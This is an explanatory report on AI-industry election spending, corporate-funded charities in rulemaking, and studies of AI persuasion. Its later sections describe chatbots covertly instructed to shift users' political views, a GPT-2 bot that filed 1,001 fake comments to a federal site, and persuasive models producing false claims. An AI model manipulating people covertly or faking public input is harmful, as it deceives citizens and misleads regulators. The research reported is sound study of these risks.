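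Published totals for the AI money supporting Bores range from $13 million to $19 million, probably because reporters count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the $13 million figure, which is consistent with the $21.3 million that *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports for the two large networks combined. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the $19 million figure. By any of these counts, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

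Bores lost on 23 June. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gives Lasher, another assembly member, 39% of the vote and Bores 35%, with Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, third on 11%. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres. About 74% of the votes went to two sponsors of the law that Leading the Future had used to single out Bores. Someone who knew only that the AI industry's main target had lost might miss this and conclude that Democrats in Manhattan had turned against AI regulation.

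The money's effect is just as hard to determine. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom Acutus had emailed, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash nearly carried him to victory (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The attacks surely made Bores better known, but Calvin supports AI regulation, and his account omits the $13 million or more that other groups spent to promote Bores. Lasher also had the retiring congressman's endorsement and Bloomberg's money. He used the AI money against Bores too, suggesting that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies that supported him. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to take no cues from either of "the two big AI companies".

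### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, and most of it went out before the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. These were among the closer ones:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and a pro-data-centre group | Graham lost |
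| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
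| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |

The sums come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The two sources don't always agree. For example, White reports $4.1 million for South Carolina.

The spending became an issue in that race because Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". That may have cost Graham votes. But Democrats did well across much of the country, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including those backed by the network that wants stricter rules. Party probably explains these defeats better than positions on AI do.

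Local ballot measures gave a clearer signal because people were voting directly on data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. This fits a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area. But the measures came from places where data centres were already contentious, and many voters were probably thinking about water, electricity bills and land. A legislator could not learn from the results whether the public wants safety tests for advanced models or a single national law.

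Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he meant that it wasn't winning close races, the November results mostly support his claim.

### What a win rate leaves out

Before November, the same groups had mostly backed winners. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, as had ten of Public First's eleven. Because Leading the Future favors lighter AI rules and Public First favors stricter ones, these records don't show which policy voters wanted.

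The groups have high win rates because they tend to back likely winners. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Suppose each favourite had a 97% chance of winning and each candidate in a competitive race had an even chance. A sponsor whose advertisements had no effect would then expect to win about 72 of the 74 races with favourites and nine of the 18 competitive ones. That is 81 of 92 races, or 88%, so Fairshake's choice of races could account for almost all of its success rate.

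Low win rates in close races can make spending look less effective than it was. Advertising that raises a candidate from 44% to 47% changes many votes, but the candidate still loses. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points, blamed the $877,000 that a Leading the Future super PAC spent on his opponent. The money may well have widened the gap, but the result alone doesn't show by how much, and a loss that large usually has other causes too. Experiments that show advertisements to some voters and not to others can isolate the effect of the advertising.

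### Influence without a changed result

A sponsor may also care less about a race's outcome than about its effect on other candidates. White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would hardly decide AI policy, and that these super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates. Carson similarly describes Public First's purpose as reassuring candidates that the "Death Star" won't turn up and destroy them if they take an interest in AI policy.

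Suppose 40 candidates want to campaign for stricter AI rules, and a sponsor spends $8 million against one of them. If ten of the others then keep quiet about the issue, the sponsor has spent $800,000 for each candidate it silenced. Voters in those ten districts can't choose a candidate who openly supports stricter rules, so the election results there show no sign that voters want them. The ten may also win comfortably, which makes their silence look popular. The spending can have this effect even if the first candidate wins, as long as the others believe it made the campaign harder.

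An unspent fund can have the same effect, since candidates don't know where the money will go next. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million in the bank.

Election spending may have affected New York's RAISE Act before anyone voted. Think Big's first recorded spending against Bores was $118,350 for advertisements. Shortly after they began, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of the bill. Hochul then persuaded legislators to accept lighter reporting duties and smaller penalties, and signed the bill in December 2025. Leading the Future now says it supports the final law. The timing is suggestive, but Hochul also had her own reason to ask for the changes, since they brought the law closer to California's.

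Researchers disagree about how much such pressure influences policymakers. Ian Vandewalker, who studies political money at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to the industry simply because it had spent so much and might do so again. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the groups are electing people who already agree with them. If Roberts is right, a lawmaker who later voted for the industry's position would be acting on views they already held, and the money would have mattered only if it helped them win. The two explanations could apply to different lawmakers.

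So far, the AI industry's opponents don't seem very intimidated. Lasher promised to pursue AI regulation after seeing what happened to Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, made an issue of AI super PAC money and won a state senate primary on the same day. The crypto industry's threat has weakened too, because Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate in November despite the $64 million it spent against him. However, these examples include only people who chose to speak, and a candidate who decided to leave AI out of the campaign would have had no reason to announce it.

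Money can also draw candidates towards a position. A candidate who saw Public First spend $13 million on Bores might take up AI safety in the hope of similar help, whatever the district's voters thought. To test whether either network has had this effect, a researcher could record what candidates said about AI before the money arrived, then compare those who faced a real prospect of spending with similar candidates who did not.

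## Funded charities, think tanks and research

Unlike a super PAC's advertisement, a charity's letter to a regulator usually looks to readers as if nobody paid for it. In 2014 Florida Power and Light, an electricity company, wanted the state's regulator to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken its energy-efficiency goals. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed comments in support that copied the company's lobbying materials word for word. The branch had received $225,000 from the company, whose donations doubled that year. The regulator cited the NAACP's comments when it sided with the utilities and cut the efficiency goals by 90%.

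*Hall of Mirrors*, by the economists Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), uses this case among others to explain how a grant can help the company that gives it. An official expects a utility to oppose rules that cost it money, and so discounts its arguments. When a civil rights group makes the same argument, the official takes it as independent confirmation, because the group has different interests. This is a mistake if the group is only repeating the company's text.

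Unlike a front group, a funded charity is a real organisation with its own members and purposes, which makes its support valuable but also gives it more to lose if the funding is exposed. When AT&T sought approval to merge with T-Mobile, the supporters who wrote to the FCC included a homeless shelter in Louisiana and GLAAD, a gay rights organisation. Both had received money from AT&T's foundation, and neither mentioned it. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after this became public.

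### Matching grants to comments

Reporters and courts uncovered most of these cases, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice is. To measure it, Bertrand and colleagues began with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500, two lists of large American firms. Many of these companies give through a foundation, which must report every grant above $5,000 on a public tax form. The team matched the recipients' names to a national register of nonprofits, and then to nearly a million comments that organisations posted on regulations.gov between 2003 and 2016. They could then see which years each company gave to each charity and which years both commented on the same rule.

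Most possible pairs of company and charity never commented on the same rule, and in an average year about 18 in every 10,000 did. A grant in the same year or the year before was associated with about 13 more pairs per 10,000, an increase of 76%. The estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a drug company's lasting interest in medical charities cannot explain the result.

| What the team measured | Difference associated with a recent grant |
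|---|---|
| Company and charity comment on the same rule | 76% more likely (46% with the strictest controls) |
| Similarity of the wording in their two comments | Higher by 6% of a standard deviation |
| Match between the two comments in negative tone | No detectable difference |
| Similarity between the company's comment and the agency's discussion of the final rule | Higher by 16% of a standard deviation |
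| Number of times the agency cites the company | 33% higher, at agencies that regularly name commenters |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 6% of a standard deviation would move an average pair of comments from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This shift is small and only marginally distinguishable from chance. The result for tone rules out the worry that charities were using their donors' vocabulary to argue the opposite, but it gives no sign that grants brought charities' and donors' attitudes closer together. The tone measure is crude, since it counts negative words from a list designed for financial reports. The study is therefore much better evidence that charities comment after a grant than that the grant changes what they write.

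Companies gave about $251 million a year to charities that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what they spent lobbying the agencies in the study. Most of this money may have paid for ordinary charitable work. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that about 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated.

### Bought or merely funded?

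The least flattering explanation for these results is that some charities sell their comments. Bertrand and colleagues describe a case in which Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the donation it began describing the scientific evidence as "unclear". Donors can also punish charities for their comments. After the NAACP's St. Louis branch criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, the coal company Peabody stopped its grants and said it gave money only "to our friends".

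Companies may also fund charities that already agree with them. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which helps poorer families and minorities get mortgages. The next year, both told regulators that a proposed rule on risky loans would shut out borrowers who could not afford a large down payment. An organisation that helps people buy their first home has its own reasons to object to such a rule, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either of deception.

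Grants to charities can mislead an agency even when they don't change any charity's position. Suppose 20 charities have studied a draft rule, and 15 support it while five oppose it. They are short of staff, so only one in five would normally comment, and the agency would receive three comments in favour and one against. If a company pays all five opponents to comment, the agency receives five comments against the rule and three in favour.

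The timing of the grants suggests that a general friendship between company and charity does not fully explain why they comment on the same rules. Under the strictest controls, a grant shortly before a comment was associated with commenting on the same rule, but a grant in the year after was not. A general friendship should have produced both associations. A company could still have noticed that a charity was about to agree with it on a particular rule and sent money then. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies often time grants so precisely, but they cannot rule it out with their data. Only an experiment that assigned grants at random could do so, and companies are unlikely to agree to one.

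The effect of the charities' comments is even harder to determine. Agencies publish a discussion of the comments with each final rule, and the team compared companies' comments with this discussion because the binding text is too terse and technical. Another possible explanation for the result is that a company that cares a great deal about a rule may fund a charity, write a better comment and also meet officials in private. The result did not change when the team accounted for the company's spending on lobbying the agency, which makes this explanation less likely. The result for citations is less robust, because it becomes much smaller when the sample includes agencies that rarely name anyone.

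Agencies also discuss many arguments in order to reject them. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that funds a charity may therefore get more of an agency's attention without getting the rule it wants.

The link between grants and comments was stronger for rules that many nonprofits commented on, and it tended to be stronger in industries that a few companies dominate. Both conditions often hold for AI rules. But the comments in the study end in 2016. The method also misses gifts that a company or its executives make outside a foundation, so a young AI company whose founders give privately would barely appear in such data.

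### Research grants and climate think tanks

A sponsor can also fund the research and commentary that charities and officials rely on. In a leaked budget for 1994, the oil company Mobil's foundation listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most of its grants. It valued a $12,500 grant to a Harvard centre for risk analysis partly because the centre had influenced clean air legislation. Another $15,000 went to a scientific academy that could "challenge the EPA behind-the-scenes". The budget is good evidence of what Mobil hoped for, but it cannot show that the money changed the scientists' conclusions.

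*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), by Justin Farrell of Yale University, compared funded and unfunded organisations on a larger scale. Farrell listed 164 organisations that opposed the scientific consensus on climate change or action to address it. Of these, 84 had received money from ExxonMobil or from foundations linked to the Koch brothers, who owned a large oil and chemicals business. Farrell collected all 40,785 texts that the organisations had written about climate change from 1993 to 2013 and used software to sort them by theme.

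According to DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, two arguments were much more common among the funded groups: that carbon dioxide is good for the planet, and that the climate is changing as part of a natural cycle. Funding made little difference to how often groups attacked Al Gore, the former vice president and climate campaigner, or argued about laws to cap and trade emissions. The result for emissions laws is a little surprising, since such laws directly threatened an oil company's profits. Perhaps nearly every group already opposed them, so funding would have made little difference.

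DeSmog acknowledges that Exxon may have chosen groups that already praised carbon dioxide. All 164 organisations were opponents from the start, so the comparison cannot show whether money turned any neutral group into an opponent. Shared staff and board members could also have spread the same arguments. In a companion study, Farrell (2016) mapped 4,556 people with ties to these organisations. DeSmog reports that the groups with Exxon or Koch money were closer to the centre of the network.

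Bertrand and colleagues followed the same company and charity over time, which makes their causal evidence stronger than that from a comparison of funded and unfunded groups. Such work needs complete records of who gave what and when, which are scarce. When *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* later combined a database of climate claims with figures on think tanks' funding, only 14 observations had the necessary data.

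### Counting capture in news reports about AI

Nobody appears to have matched corporate grants to comments on AI rules. The broadest survey of the AI industry's methods, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), is based on news coverage. Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 articles for 27 techniques in five categories and counted 249 instances. The techniques include lobbying, hiring former officials, sponsoring conferences, funding research, and promoting studies that lack scientific rigour. The two most common categories were attempts to shape research and public debate, and breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

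The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but the counts depend heavily on how the team found the articles. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and the other 75 from the news agency Reuters, from periods around AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. Hiring between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters articles. Researchers worried about lobbying probably share articles about it, while Reuters reports the day's events and may leave out routine meetings, so neither lobbying figure measures how often companies lobby.

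Readers also disagreed about what counted as a technique. Two team members read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 articles they marked no technique in common. They discussed their differences and dropped the cases they could not settle, so the final list is more conservative than the first readings. Another pair might still have reached a different total.

An instance of a technique does not by itself show that industry captured policy, because the study did not check whether any policy changed as a result. A chief executive who complains about red tape may also be right. Birhane and colleagues say they make no claim about causes. *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary from the University of Edinburgh, which was involved in the study, also states that the team "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.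 The summary describes all 100 articles as coverage of the summits and negotiations, but only the 75 from Reuters were selected that way.

Their review of earlier research covers the kind of funding Mobil's foundation provided. AI companies pay for doctoral students, employ academics who also publish under a university's name, and control much of the computing power that researchers need. They also sponsor conferences on the harms of AI, including the one that published Birhane and colleagues' paper. The paper's acceptance shows that sponsors don't control everything such a conference publishes, but any influence on what people choose to study would be harder to see.

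### What businesses cite in AI proceedings

If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments ought to be full of it. Tran and colleagues tested this idea, known as information capture, on the comments they had gathered from 40 federal AI proceedings. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter after allowing for length. Their estimates imply roughly these numbers for a comment of typical length:

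| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times |

Tran and colleagues find little sign that comments alone allow the industry to capture regulators in this way. But they also note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. Their finding is therefore compatible with that of Birhane and colleagues, who looked for techniques in all of these places.

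The citation gap between industry and other groups is narrower than it looks from the figures for individual businesses. Trade associations often speak for the same companies, and their total citations showed no clear statistical difference from those of universities or civil society groups. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A company may write a short letter about its own experience and leave its association to make the case with sources.

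Self-citation was common in every group. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. Officials can better judge whether a comment draws on independent evidence by checking whose work it cites than by checking whether it came from a company.

The number of citations also does not measure their quality. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen an official's choices, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But they did not examine how commenters used the sources, and a group could cite a court case, a government report and a journal article that all support its side. They also could not test whether the evidence influenced regulators, because many of the proceedings have not yet produced a rule.

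Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by the organisation they belonged to and did not trace its donors. A charity that had received a large grant from an AI company would therefore count as civil society, and a university paper that the company had paid for would count as academic research. If grants worked as Bertrand and colleagues fear, they would make the industry's share of the evidence look smaller. A researcher could check by matching commenters in these 40 proceedings with foundations' tax forms.

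### Philanthropy and AI safety groups

That check should include charitable foundations as well as companies, because donors also fund much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of manufacturing alarm. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge against company executives in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions. He argues that they talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. In March 2023 some executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warnings about extinction, and some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

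This sequence fits the charge but does not prove it. An executive who sincerely feared a catastrophe, but did not trust competitors to stop, might also have called for a pause and carried on with the work. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives probably noticed the story was working, rather than planning it together.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whose company sells AI courses, objects to organisations that survey people to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example is a large British study, which found that warnings about human extinction mostly failed, while messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and harm to children worked better. He also says that big AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to block free open-source models that compete with their own.

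Kayser-Bril thinks alarm about AI helps companies escape regulation, while Ng thinks it leads to too much regulation. They also disagree about whether talk of extinction persuades people, though both could be right if it impressed politicians in Brussels but not the British public. Neither names the foundations that fund AI safety groups, so their arguments apply to philanthropy only if those groups behave as the two critics describe.

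Nearly every professional campaign tests its messages, so testing does not show that a group invented its concern. Someone who fears extinction may also worry about children. But if a group mainly wants safety tests for advanced models and wins supporters by talking about how much water data centres use, officials cannot assume that those supporters want safety tests. Build American AI's appeals to "beat China" raise the same problem on the other side of the debate.

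Philanthropic funders can reply that, unlike companies, they don't profit from the rules they seek. A foundation sells no AI models and gains no customers when Congress requires a safety test. This matters because a commercial stake is one of the main reasons to discount what a sponsor pays others to say. But the reply doesn't apply to every donor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are major donors to AI safety work, and both invested in Anthropic in a 2021 round that Tallinn led. Anthropic, which funds Public First's campaign for stricter rules, could gain from requirements that smaller competitors struggle to meet, or lose from requirements that slow its own releases. An investment is therefore a reason for officials to ask about a donor's motives, but it doesn't establish what those motives are.

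A funder with nothing to gain financially can still make support for a view look broader than it is. If a single foundation funds eight of the ten groups that testify for a safety rule, all eight may be sincere, and some might have had no staff to send without the grant. But a committee that counts ten separate endorsements overlooks that one funder helped choose most of the speakers, just as the company helped choose the five critics in the invented example. Testimony from safety groups that have many unrelated funders, or that held the same position before their first grant, would be better evidence of wide support.

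Officials can make these comparisons only if they know who the funders are. Birhane and colleagues name five philanthropic funders of their lab at the end of their paper, but AT&T's grantees told the FCC nothing about their funders.

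## Persuasion and letter-writing by AI systems

Most of the campaigns described so far needed people to write or talk, such as canvassers in bowling alleys and mothers with Instagram accounts. Hiring people costs money, and some of them later speak to reporters. A sponsor can now give much of this work to a language model, which can write a different letter for every supporter, tailor an argument to its reader, answer objections, and send the first message itself. The Wire by Acutus apparently used AI to email people for comment, and CiviClick advertises AI tools for writing messages. Researchers have tested most of these abilities, and some matter much more than others.

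### Letters that don't match

Campaigns could mass-produce public comments before language models existed. One campaign in the 2017 net neutrality docket produced 1.3 million comments by swapping phrases in a template. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* illustrates the method with a sentence from that campaign, which had eight slots with three interchangeable phrases for each, giving 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Analysts could find the template afterwards because every version had the same structure, but a language model doesn't need a template.

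In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a federal website would accept machine-written comments in a consultation on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on past public comments and wrote a program to submit the results. Over four days the program filed 1,001 comments, 55% of the 1,810 that the site received. Weiss then withdrew the program's comments. When 108 online workers tried to tell a selection of them from human ones, they were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

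Weiss later cautioned in a mailing-list email that the model could not just produce 1,000 comments that all passed as human. Still, the attack took only about a week to build. Some of the comments also described the personal experience of invented patients, which gives an agency false evidence as well as a false count of commenters.

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a similar test on elected officials. They used GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to write hundreds of letters on six issues. They then sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 state legislators, some written by the model and others by people. They reasoned that a busy office would reply less often to a message it recognised as robotic. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports nearly identical reply rates for the two kinds of letter on gun control and health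 policy. On education the machine's letters got more replies, though the difference could be due to chance. Overall, legislators seemed to find the machine's letters almost as credible as the human ones. However, replies are a weak measure because an office can answer a letter politely and then ignore it.

Both experiments used models that are now very old, and newer research mostly tests whether machine text can change people's minds rather than whether it can pass as human. Language models have also written replies to real consultations, including those that Philip Morris's online tool wrote for thousands of its customers. Varied wording now costs a sponsor almost nothing, so congressional staff can no longer treat it as good evidence that the writers made an effort.

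A sponsor still needs names to put on the letters. It can forge them, which carries the legal risks that the net neutrality vendors faced, or persuade real people to sign. A chatbot could persuade someone and then draft their letter, so the official would receive a unique message from a real constituent who believed what it said.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far. British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the team compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The study collected nearly 77,000 responses from more than 42,000 people and covered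 707 issues.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about nine points. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring arguments to participants, using their views and in some cases their age, gender and party as well, added only about 0.4 points. A sponsor may therefore gain more by varying letters to hide their common origin than by fitting arguments to each reader.

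Of the eight strategies the team tried, giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well.

But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. About 81% of all claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to rely on information. The team estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings could move opinion by about 16 points, with roughly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

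The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A sponsor could therefore mislead people without meaning to, by asking a model for as many facts as possible.

Instructing a model to be accurate can make it less persuasive, at least when the position it argues for is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could strengthen belief as well as weaken it, but they became far less effective at promoting conspiracies when they had to stick to accurate information. The same instruction would limit persuasion less in an argument about AI regulation, because a model can find plenty of true facts for either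 side and leave out the rest.

Sponsors can also avoid any limits that large AI companies place on political persuasion by running an open model themselves. Hackenburg's team had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

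### Against debaters and canvassers

Whether nine points is a lot depends on how persuasive a person would be in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including competitive debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

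| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved by an amount small enough that it could have been due to chance.

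AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When AI had to write at a debater's length and pace, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. A campaign that works through short text messages would probably lose most of this advantage. But it could still reach thousands of voters at once, at very little cost, with AI as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

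AI also did better at getting people to act. The team gave participants £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, AI got people to sign petitions, which is closer to the kind of action lobbyists want. However, the fact-heavy conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to take political action.

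The human persuaders were at some disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text, and canvassers usually talk to people in person, where rapport may matter more. The results therefore don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a good canvasser at the door.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot can try to persuade people only when an opportunity arises. They built a chatbot like the popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks.

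One group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then, as part of the final survey, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

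| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month, towards the side the chatbot argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Likely range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Words about basic income in a typical conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance. But a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect from the covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

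Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the topic because it is relevant to jobs, money and the effects of AI, but the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw an argument.

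The rarity of the persuasive remarks doesn't fully explain their weak effect, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the others. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

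The comparison is somewhat biased toward open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, when it was probably strongest, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. But participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would have with many ordinary users.

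### From the laboratory to a campaign

A campaign first has to get people to talk. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* experiment and the conspiracy study, calls this a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Participants in the contest with the debaters typically chatted for 14 minutes. Few people would give a stranger's political text message that long, and those who did would probably be more interested in politics than most. People may also resent the attempt. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines how people in the United States and Britain judge such messages, and describes a penalty for trying to persuade and another for using AI.

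If a sponsor texted a million voters and 2% agreed to a full conversation, it would talk to 20,000 people. If they responded like the participants in the open conversation, about 4,200 would change sides, or 0.4% of the million. If the same million people already used a chatbot whose maker gave it covert instructions, 10,000 would change sides, assuming the 1-point estimate is right. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need open persuasion to have a meaningful effect, but by this arithmetic open persuasion moves more people only if at least one in twenty agrees to talk. However, only the chatbot's maker could run the covert version, and the 1-point estimate is very uncertain.

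Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 experiment, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to AI or to the human persuaders, most of them about ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the number of converts in the example fell by the same proportion, about 600 of the 4,200 would remain.

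How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the sponsor wants. Fading is a serious problem for a campaign that starts talking to voters in January about a November election. It hardly matters when a consultation closes within days, because someone who is persuaded for only one evening can still submit a comment that stays in the docket permanently.

Opponents can also respond in a real campaign, whereas experiments usually let only one side speak. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. If both sides use equally good chatbots, much of their effect may cancel out. Many AI rules are obscure, and the advantage from using chatbots would be greatest on obscure rules where only one side has organised.

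AI also saves campaigns less money than the low price of generating text suggests. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with ordinary campaign methods and included the cost of reaching people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their estimate as $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for the usual methods. That saving is useful but won't transform a campaign that already has $100 million. It might matter more to a small group that could not otherwise afford to campaign.

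*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in practice, signs of it would have appeared outside experiments by now, and that none have. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, but this shows only that the people running them think it is worth trying. Few campaigns measure their effects with a proper control group, and those that do have little reason to publish the results. The lack of visible effects is therefore evidence against very large ones, but a shift of a percentage point or two could easily go unnoticed.

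### When the chatbot's maker has a stake

Many people ask chatbots about politics, so AI companies could try to persuade the public through their own products, an option that tobacco and oil companies never had. The companies that make the most persuasive chatbots also lobby governments on chatbot regulation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four American developers in survey experiments with 19,145 responses in total. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

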